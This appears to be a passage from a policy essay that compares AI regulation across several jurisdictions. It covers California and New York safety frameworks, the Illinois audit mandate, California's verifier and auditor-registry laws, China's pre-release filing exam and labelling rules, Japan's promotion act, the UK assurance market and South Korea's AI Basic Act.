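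Developers can change their promises too. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cybersecurity tests. The final version, released the following month, left them out. SB 53 would require a company to publish and justify such a change within 30 days, but would not forbid it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not stop.

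A company can even leave its strongest promises out of its compliance document. Anthropic has a long-standing voluntary policy and, since December 2025, a separate framework for complying with SB 53. Stelling and colleagues judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic could break a promise made only in the voluntary policy without breaching its framework, though the law would still bar it from misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

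The fines alone are unlikely to deter many companies. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. Bad publicity may matter more, and the laws make it easier for journalists, investors and employees to notice when a company lowers its standards. This is an improvement over voluntary frameworks, which a company could rewrite without explanation. But this transparency gives the public little protection from a developer that openly takes large risks.

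In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model could find security flaws, and offered it only to selected organisations. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have chosen differently. The AI Office has since gained the power to restrict a model in the EU. California and New York can punish a developer for ignoring its own limits, but their laws don't set any limits.

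## The case for independent audits of AI developers

A penalty for ignoring a safety framework works only if somebody notices the violation, and under California and New York law most of the evidence comes from the developer itself. Supporters of independent audits want an outsider to go into the company regularly, compare what it does with what it promised, and report the result.

Companies sometimes have commercial reasons not to disclose what their software does. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of one of the audit bills, gives an example from the 1980s, when American Airlines offered its booking software to other airlines. An audit found that the software put American's own flights at the top of any search, even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president did not deny this during a congressional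 investigation, and said the extra market share was the reason for having built the system. A traveller who saw only the list of flights had little chance of spotting the bias.

Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, argues that governments lack the technical expertise to do the audits themselves. It wants the state to set safety goals and approve private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to devise and apply the tests. IVOs would compete for clients and could change their methods without waiting for a new statute. In ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says the model "keeps pace with the technology instead of freezing a single test into law". James Maroney, the state senator behind a pilot in Connecticut, makes the same argument about speed.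 Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers.

PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that Daniel Didech, who sponsored the audit law in the state's House, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, dangerous technologies that governments made safer without banning them.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In March 2024 it favoured third-party testing but thought it was not yet obvious which standards would work. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. His proposal followed the example of aviation and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed, which goes much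 further than what Illinois has adopted.

### How an Illinois audit will work

Illinois is the only state that requires a yearly independent audit of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill had passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk.

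The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the Senate passed, sets out the procedure:

1. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an auditor each year. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days before the duty starts.
2. The developer chooses the auditor, who must have demonstrated competence and have worked with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee must not depend on the result.
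3. The developer gives the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its public documents. It can insist that she read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.
4. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". She explains any material deviation, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. She also describes her methods and any conflicts of interest.
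5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

As in California, the developer can redact sensitive details if it justifies doing so. Under the Senate's version, officials who ask for the report also receive a redacted copy. If an auditor found that a company guards its model weights badly, the state's own experts might therefore never read the details.

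Only the attorney general can sue for the act's main penalties, which have the same limits as New York's, $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to hire an auditor and failing to follow the framework. An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty by itself, but the attorney general can use it to decide what to investigate.

### Compliance and safety

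An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has done what it was required to do. Suppose the developer's framework requires staff to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a nerve agent, and a senior executive to approve the results before release. The auditor would look for records of the test and the approval, and check whether the executive could in practice have refused. If the test was too easy, the developer could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

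The auditor may sometimes have to examine the evidence for a developer's public claims, because the section of the act that she audits also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For example, if the developer has told the public that its model cannot help with weapons, she can hardly confirm compliance without asking for evidence. But the act does not expressly require her to test the model, and the developer is paying for her time. The duty to report safety incidents is in a separate section, so the audit may not cover that duty in full.

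A compliance audit is still worth having because outsiders cannot see some broken promises. Anyone could see that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, but an outsider would not know if a company's staff had skipped half the tests in its framework.

### California's verifiers and auditor registry

California's legislators have tried repeatedly to require AI audits. An early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, and early versions of bills on health care and companion chatbots included similar requirements. None of these requirements had become law by July 2026. In a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill on auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They complained that auditors had no common procedures and no system for policing their conduct.

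Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that begin to fill this gap. Neither makes a developer undergo an audit.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers (IVOs) and procedures for suspending or removing them. An applicant must prove its qualifications and name the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, handles conflicts of interest properly and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge market rates but cannot let its fee depend on its findings. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes relevant to its independence.

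The act sets no date for the first designation. It also states that designating verifiers does not mean the state endorses any AI system.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards, one for compliance with state law and a higher one for systems that go well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final text contains neither the commission nor the two levels. Fathom's plan relies on government to set the goals that private verifiers measure AI systems against, but California will decide only who is qualified to assess AI, not how safe it should be. Two IVOs could therefore judge the same model by different standards and reach opposite conclusions without breaking a rule.

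AB 1405 regulates people who audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The main rules are these:

- Auditors must list the California laws they audit under, their certifications and the standards they apply. They must also give the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate.
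- They may not audit a system or process that they helped to design or run.
- They may not assign someone who worked on the subject of the audit for the client in the previous 12 months.
- Their reports must state what they could not examine, including gaps in the access they received.
- They must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years.

Registration is weaker than a licence. The agency gives auditors a number and publishes what they submit, but the act does not require an examination. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following those of their own profession. The audit report goes to the client, which does not have to publish it under the act, so the public may not learn what the audit found.

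### Other states and Congress

Virginia has so far ordered only a study. SB 384 / HB 797 directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate the development of a framework for IVOs. Fathom (2026) calls this "landmark" legislation, which overstates its effect, because the law does not approve any verifiers.

Connecticut will test the idea in a pilot. The pilot first passed in SB 5, but HB 5222, now *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), replaced it with a substantially similar version (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs, which will check AI models against standards for reducing risk and preventing harm. Companies take part voluntarily. Those that pass receive a seal of approval and, in Fathom's words, "evidentiary support" if someone sues them. An institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and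 recommend whether to make it permanent. If enough companies volunteer, that evaluation could provide the first real evidence on Fathom's approach.

At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the California committee's summary, a Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and discipline those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted materials and access to staff. The IVO would check compliance and judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. That second task goes well beyond the Illinois audit, because a developer could fail for having a poor framework even if it had fully complied with it.

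| Measure | Is the check compulsory? | What the assessor examines | Who vets the assessor | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Compliance and internal controls | The developer, under rules in the act | A published report; the attorney general can sue over violations |
| California SB 813 | No | Risks of a system or model | The state designates IVOs | A court can consider the audit |
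| California AB 1405 | No new duty to have an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | Auditors must register from 2029 | A report to the client |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Risk reduction and harm prevention | The state approves up to five IVOs | A seal and support in lawsuits |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | Compliance and the adequacy of safeguards | A federal centre licenses IVOs | The centre can refer cases to the US attorney general |

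### Whether Congress should override the states

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption, and one proposal would bar some state AI laws for three years.

The argument for barring states from requiring their own audits is strongest for frontier models. A developer normally offers the same model in every state, so several states gain little by each ordering its own audit of how the company manages it. TechNet, a technology trade association, warns that states could adopt technically incompatible best practices. OpenAI says in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a patchwork of laws would divert developers' resources from safety, especially at small firms. The Illinois audit would not burden small firms, since it applies only to large frontier developers. More audits also increase the security risk, because each additional auditor with access to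 confidential material could leak it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's statement of support for the two California bills, Lehane (2026) prefers federal rules partly because they could set consistent standards for security and access.

Opponents of a bar can reply that Congress has not yet written the rules that would replace the states' laws. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, says in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. Three years is also a long time in this field, where Anthropic went from doubting that anyone knew what to test for to demanding binding rules in little more than two years. And state laws differ less than critics suggest, at least for frontier developers, because California, New York and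 Illinois use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Lehane hopes that states will converge on safeguards that Congress can later adopt, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

Illinois already has a way to avoid duplication. If federal rules on risk assessment, incident reporting and independent audits are at least equivalent to its own, the state can designate them, and developers can follow the federal rules instead. This order seems better because developers can switch only once equally strong federal rules exist. Barring state rules first would leave the public with less protection for three years and guarantee nothing afterwards.

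By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither a national audit requirement nor the three-year bar. The state laws could still face a challenge from the Trump administration, which prefers voluntary cooperation with AI companies. In July the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that the federal government had not challenged the frontier AI laws of California and New York, but the firm considered Illinois's law more exposed because it requires audits.

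### Objections to private auditors

An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still replace an auditor it finds too strict. California's registry has more detailed rules on independence, though legislators relaxed one of them. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could join the client soon after it ends.

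Anthropic suggests a more thorough remedy, which is to fund evaluators with government money or a pooled fund so that they would not depend financially on any one developer. No state has adopted this. If verifiers needed a licence, as in the federal draft, they could at least lose it for approving bad work.

Critics also doubt that auditors know how to do the job. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, called the Illinois requirement "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who supports the California laws as a first step, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined standard. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but unlike accountants, testers of frontier models mostly lack such standards.

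How serious this is depends on what the auditor has to decide. Checking whether an executive signed a document before a release date requires little new science, so Illinois can reasonably start audits in 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before then. Under the federal draft, IVOs would have to judge whether safeguards are adequate, but many risks have no agreed test. Anthropic argued in 2024 that people would learn what works only by building a prototype system and collecting evidence. This is a good argument for pilots such as Connecticut's, and for caution about how much legal weight to give early audits.

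Rewarding companies that volunteer for audits creates another problem. Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself, his parents sue, and the company tells the court that an IVO verified its product. If the IVO tested mainly for cyberattacks, its approval proves almost nothing about the boy's case, but it might still impress a jury. Strong legal protection for audited companies would make this worse, because a company could buy a narrow audit and use it to defend itself over harms the audit didn't cover.

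Supporters can answer that few companies will volunteer for an audit without some benefit, and that a company that took real care deserves credit for it. SB 813 sensibly makes an audit that follows an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so the parents' lawyer can still show the jury what the IVO failed to test. Illinois makes audits compulsory, so it doesn't need to attract volunteers with protection in court, and it offers none.

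## The case for state testing before release: China

The auditors in Illinois can report that a developer broke its promises, but they cannot stop it from releasing a model. In China, a company must give officials access to a chatbot before offering it to the public, and the officials can withhold approval until its answers satisfy them. Unlike the auditors, the officials do not depend on the company for their pay.

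Chinese regulators reason that a chatbot that millions of people consult can spread harmful content quickly, so the state should check it before release. *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (CCTV News, 2026) reports a similar argument by Wang Limei, a law professor, for a draft regulation on internet services in general. Wang argued that approval at the outset ensures that providers have basic security systems and keeps them from entering the market with known weaknesses.

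Officials deny that this sacrifices growth for safety. The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), issued by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other agencies. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight. *恪守向上向善 AI产业方能行稳致远* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, calls safety a seat belt for the industry rather than a brake. It mentions children addicted to virtual relationships and companies misusing private data, and warns that innovation without a safety baseline will backfire.

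### Who has to file, and what officials do

The Interim Measures have applied since 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. A service must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (the translation given in Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*).

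Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. In practice, the phrase covers all the usual public chatbots and image generators. It probably doesn't cover a tool that an employer uses to rank its own job applicants, even though that is a standard example of high-risk AI in the EU.

Companies face two filings with confusingly similar names. The algorithm filing dates from 2022, when it applied to recommendation software, and is largely a formality. The model filing is much harder. An official guide, the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes how it works:

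1. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and gets a form.
2. It assesses its own service and prepares the documents. These include a security assessment report, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office test accounts, some with its extra content filters on and some with them off, so that testers can tell what the model does without them.
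4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company changes it and applies again.
5. The national office reviews the documents and the technology a second time, then issues a filing number or sends the company back to start a new filing.

An app that only calls a model already on the list goes through a lighter registration with the local office and needs no security assessment report.

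Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many firms now merely register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan, at least for that province, because a company gets a number only after passing both reviews.

By 31 October 2026 the national office had accepted 1,245 services, and local offices had registered another 955 apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The national office had accepted 190 services as of August 2024. Each app must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, which users can look up in the official list. The list does not include scores, and officials do not publish failures.

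### The exam

Companies' self-tests come from a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups and recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
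| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harming health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medical or financial services | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern the first two groups. The provider can distribute the other 870 as it likes. It must update the bank at least once a month.

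The provider tests the model on at least 1,000 questions from the bank with people checking the answers, and on at least 1,000 with software checking them. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

A chatbot could score well by refusing to discuss anything awkward, so the standard adds two tests, each with its own bank of at least 500 questions. One bank contains questions the chatbot should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer. The second covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each bank. To pass, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of those from the first bank and at most 5% of those from the second.

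Suppose a company tests a new chatbot, then makes it more cautious and tests it again:

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 930 | 945 |
| Safe answers, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 915 | 930 |
| Forbidden questions | 300 | At least 285 refused | 279 refused: fail | 291 refused |
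| Permitted questions | 300 | At most 15 refused | 9 refused | 18 refused: fail |

The first version answers too many questions it should refuse. The second version fixes this but refuses harmless questions about Chinese history. Both fail because a model has to pass every part of the test. The company must teach the chatbot to tell the two kinds of question apart, which is harder than making it more cautious.

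The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a data source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items of training data, at least 96% must be acceptable.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Since 1 September 2025, separate rules have required AI-generated content to carry a label people can see or hear, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in a recording, and another in the file's metadata. The metadata label records that AI made the content, which provider's service produced it and a reference number. Chinese platforms must check for these labels, which the EU's marking rules do not require of platforms. If the metadata contains a label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the platform finds only traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

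A platform can restrict, remove or block unlabelled content and limit the account that posted it, according to Upstream News's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026). This gives platforms a reason to be strict, and they make mistakes. The Beijing Internet Court's *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026) describes a platform that judged a written answer by a user, Tang, to be unlabelled AI writing, hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI and appealed without success. The platform told the court that software and a human reviewer had examined the text, but refused to explain how, citing trade secrets.

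The court sided with Tang. People who type a spontaneous answer have no drafts to show as proof, whereas the platform controls its detection software, so the platform had to give evidence or a reasonable explanation. It had given neither, and the court ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records. The ruling gives users some protection against false accusations, which will be a problem for any labelling law that makes platforms look for missing labels.

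### The 2026 rules on AI companions

On 15 July 2026 China added binding rules for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Ordinary customer service and study assistants are exempt. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind users who show signs of dependence with a pop-up or something equally prominent.

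Latham & Watkins, a law firm, explains that the provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial office before launch and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The second assessment is sensible because an AI companion may seem harmless with 500 testers, and its effect on lonely people may show only after many of them have used it for months.

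### What a pass proves

China's exam gives companies a clearer standard than the AI Act, which requires "appropriate" accuracy. To pass, a model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions, and an official can repeat the count.

These numbers are less firm than they look, however, because the standard leaves each provider to write its own criteria for deciding whether an answer harms the national image. Providers may also need to score higher than the published pass marks. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft, cites NetEase, a company that sells compliance services, as saying that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard does. NetEase advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and refuse at least 97% of the forbidden ones. Officials can ask for more because the standard is formally only a recommendation.

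A single pass mark for all 31 risks can also let a chatbot with a serious fault pass. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains only 20 on privacy, a random draw of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A chatbot could give away private information in all ten answers and lose only one percentage point. Passing the main test is therefore weak evidence about any particular risk outside the first two groups.

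A chatbot can also pass by luck. One that refuses 94% of forbidden questions in the long run should fail, but it would still refuse at least 285 out of 300 in roughly one test in four. The company runs this test itself, and the scoring rules don't limit how often it can draw a new sample.

Companies may hire an outside firm to do the testing, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none did. Most therefore write the questions, mark the answers and report the results themselves. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

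Officials then run their own tests, which makes cheating on the internal test much less useful. But they have never published what they test. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other organisations, which the lawyers did not name. Outsiders cannot tell whether these testers are competent or treat a start-up and a state-owned company alike.

The lawyers and other insiders agreed that the officials' tests concentrate on content. The standard has the same priorities. It requires a list of blocked keywords with at least 200 for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but it doesn't require any for privacy or fraud. None of the standard's 31 risks is specifically that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, the dangers that California's law addresses. An earlier technical document from 2024 told developers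 to pay attention to such risks, but the draft of the national standard dropped that passage.

The most serious objection to calling this a test of trustworthiness is that some of its criteria are political. Bit Wise illustrates the limits of the question-and-answer format with an invented conversation about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, in which the chatbot is supposed to avoid the subject. A chatbot that gave a truthful account would fail that part of the exam, so for a student who wants to know what happened, the filing number is evidence that the chatbot will not tell her. Many of the other criteria, such as those on discrimination, defamation and harm to health, would be reasonable in any country, but the published result doesn't separate them from the political ones.

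Testing before release has not kept faulty products off the market. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI websites, apps and agents, according to the CAC's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). That is more than six times the 2,200 services and apps on the official lists. The targets included unfiled models, weak content filters and missing labels. The CAC did not break the total down by fault, so it is unclear how many products had skipped the tests and how many had passed them but later broke the rules.

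### Incentives in China and Europe

A European provider that assesses its own hiring tool gains from judging it leniently, at least until someone complains. A Chinese provider knows that two offices will examine its service before it earns anything from the public, so it has a much stronger reason to fix early any problems they are likely to notice.

A company that expects an exam on political content will spend its money preparing for that and has less reason to look for other problems, so a chatbot's poor medical advice may get less attention. The AI Act is better designed in this respect because it requires providers to identify the foreseeable risks of their own products, including ones that no examiner has thought of. It is unclear whether providers will do so honestly without an examiner.

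Each system also gives companies a reason to avoid the check. European providers can claim an exemption. Bit Wise suggests that Chinese companies may sell to businesses instead of the public, or launch abroad while they wait for approval. The first users of an untested chatbot would then be foreigners, whom the Interim Measures do not protect.

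## The case for promotion, existing law and voluntary assurance

A company in Japan can launch a chatbot without first showing it to an official. If the chatbot harms someone, the government can advise the company to change it, and the victim can sue under ordinary law. Supporters of this approach expect most AI-specific duties written today to turn out wrong, because nobody can foresee which faults will matter in a few years. They can point to the EU, which postponed its rules for high-risk AI before they applied, and to Colorado, which replaced its first AI law before that law took effect.

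They also argue that existing law already covers most of the harm. An employer in London that rejects women because of their sex breaks equality law whether a manager or a ranking tool made the choice. An AI statute that banned the same conduct would mainly add paperwork.

Supporters of voluntary assurance think trust will grow faster if governments publish guidance and help an assurance market develop. Employers would prefer tools checked by a respected specialist, so providers would pay for checks that no law requires. Illinois has made audits compulsory while auditors still lack agreed standards, and a voluntary market would give auditors time to improve their methods.

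The case for promotion depends mostly on the claim about existing law. If existing law covers nearly all the harm from AI, a government loses little by waiting to legislate, even if the market for assurance grows slowly.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, largely because the country was falling behind in AI. It ranked twelfth in the world for private AI investment, according to *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). The government wants Japan to become the world's "most AI-friendly country". It follows a philosophy called agile governance, which avoids rigid early rules, partly because they may hinder innovation.

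The act sets out five principles:

- AI policy should fit Japan's existing laws on science and digital society.
- The state should promote AI as a foundation of the economy, with national security in mind.
- Promotion should cover every stage from basic research to practical use.
- AI development and use should be transparent, to prevent misuse and violations of people's rights.
- Japan should help lead the writing of international norms.

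Only the transparency principle deals directly with protecting people. Most of the act's duties fall on the government. An AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all other ministers join, draws up a national Basic AI Plan. The Cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025. Companies have one direct duty, to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, and the act contains no fines.

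Companies can find more practical advice in the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first issued in 2024 and revised in March 2026. The guidelines address developers, providers and business users of AI separately. They advise business users, such as an employer with a ranking tool, to use AI only as the provider intended and to watch for bias in the data they enter. A company that ignores the guidelines faces no penalty for that alone.

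If the tool ranks women lower at several large employers, the government can gather information, analyse the case as a possible violation of rights, and give the provider guidance or advice. If the provider does nothing, officials might name it publicly. FPF bases this on Japanese news reports that the government could probably name companies in serious cases. FPF suggests that damage to a company's brand could be a powerful deterrent in Japan, where businesses value their reputation highly.

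That is plausible for a famous Japanese manufacturer. A small software firm that job applicants have never heard of has less to lose, and so does a foreign company with few customers in Japan. The government also has to discover the problem first. The act does not require the employer to tell applicants that software ranked them, so few of them would know enough to complain. Japan's data protection law still applies to the tool, and it may protect applicants more than the act does.

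### Regulation by sector in the UK

The UK has no general AI statute either. Each regulator applies its own laws to AI in its field, and companies must still comply with data protection, equality and consumer law. A woman who suspects that an employer's ranking tool discriminated against her can take the employer to an employment tribunal or complain to the data protection regulator.

British regulators mostly defend this system. According to Computer Weekly, they told a parliamentary committee that the Equality Act and related laws largely cover discrimination by AI. But they lack staff and money, so they usually act after something has gone wrong. They also said they can regulate only the use and deployment of AI, which leaves the company that built the ranking tool largely outside their control.

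Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considers this a serious defect. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the law as "patchy and confused" and finds that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers by contract. An employer that signs such a contract is liable for faults it can neither see nor repair. The committee wants an AI bill, a dedicated regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. The regulators' evidence is compatible with the committee's criticism, because discrimination can be illegal in every case and still go unpunished if nobody detects it.

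### Building a market for assurance

The UK government's plan for detecting faults relies on private specialists. According to its 2025 roadmap, the country's 524 AI assurance companies added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed about 12,500 people, an average of roughly £1.9 million and 24 employees per company. The roadmap projects that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI disappear, which would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years.

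The size of the AI assurance market does not show that the work is good. The roadmap itself cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. An employer who pays for a bias audit therefore needs a way to tell a good auditor from a bad one, and the government considered three options.

| Route | Who or what earns the mark | Main benefit | Main difficulty |
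|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | An individual assessor | Clients can see who has the right skills | Requires training and an agreed list of skills |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms' audits become more consistent | Slow and costly; may fix a method before experts agree on it |
| Accreditation | An assurance firm | The national accreditation service vouches for its competence and impartiality | Few standards exist to assess firms against |

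The government chose to begin with professionalisation because it thinks the market is too young for the other two. Experience in cybersecurity supports some of this caution. Certification under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms avoided it because of the cost. An AI auditing method that took that long to certify might be outdated by the time it was approved.

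In 2026 the government backed an AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT. The trade association techUK leads its industry advisory group. In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, list the skills assessors need, and identify the information assessors require from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). A certificate for professionals could follow, probably starting with auditors. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

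techUK reports that investors and insurers have begun to ask for evidence of assurance, and that buyers increasingly write AI governance into contracts. These are the forces a voluntary market needs, although techUK represents companies that sell AI and gives no figures. The roadmap also leaves out certification of AI products. Even if the plan succeeds, the employer will learn that an auditor is qualified, while the decision to have the ranking tool audited at all will stay with those who have to pay for it.

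### Whether Britain will pass an AI law

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their products. The government therefore tests the most advanced models itself through the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 specialists. But developers take part voluntarily. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that developers need not grant access before release, disclose incidents or act when the institute considers a model more dangerous than they do. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt a release.

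On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislates further. He hopes for a deal at the G20 summit in November 2027. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) notes that the government has set no timetable for an AI bill. The government is proceeding with a narrower Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

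On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty and said that no single country could pass such a law by itself. Britain depends on American models, and he fears that developers might withhold them. Officials also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to those models if a new regulator were created (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

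Reynolds is right that Britain cannot force an American company to sell there. But the leading American developers still do business in the EU, which has binding rules and can fine them. Britain is a smaller market with less bargaining power, so there is a real risk that they would withdraw, though nobody has shown that it is large. If the government's fear is justified, voluntary testing has a weakness too, since developers could end the arrangement whenever officials asked for something they disliked.

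### South Korea's mixed approach

South Korea combines promotion with binding duties. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, reports that legislators like to say 80–90% of it promotes the industry. The rest of the Act applies mainly to three kinds of AI. The table follows *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US Commercial Service guide for exporters, and adds the duty on foreign companies.

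| Who or what the rule covers | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Use in a sensitive field such as healthcare, energy or hiring | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep records and provide human oversight |
| Generative AI | None | Tell users in advance; label output, especially realistic images, video and audio |
| Very large systems | More than 10^26 training operations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights | Identify, assess and reduce risks |
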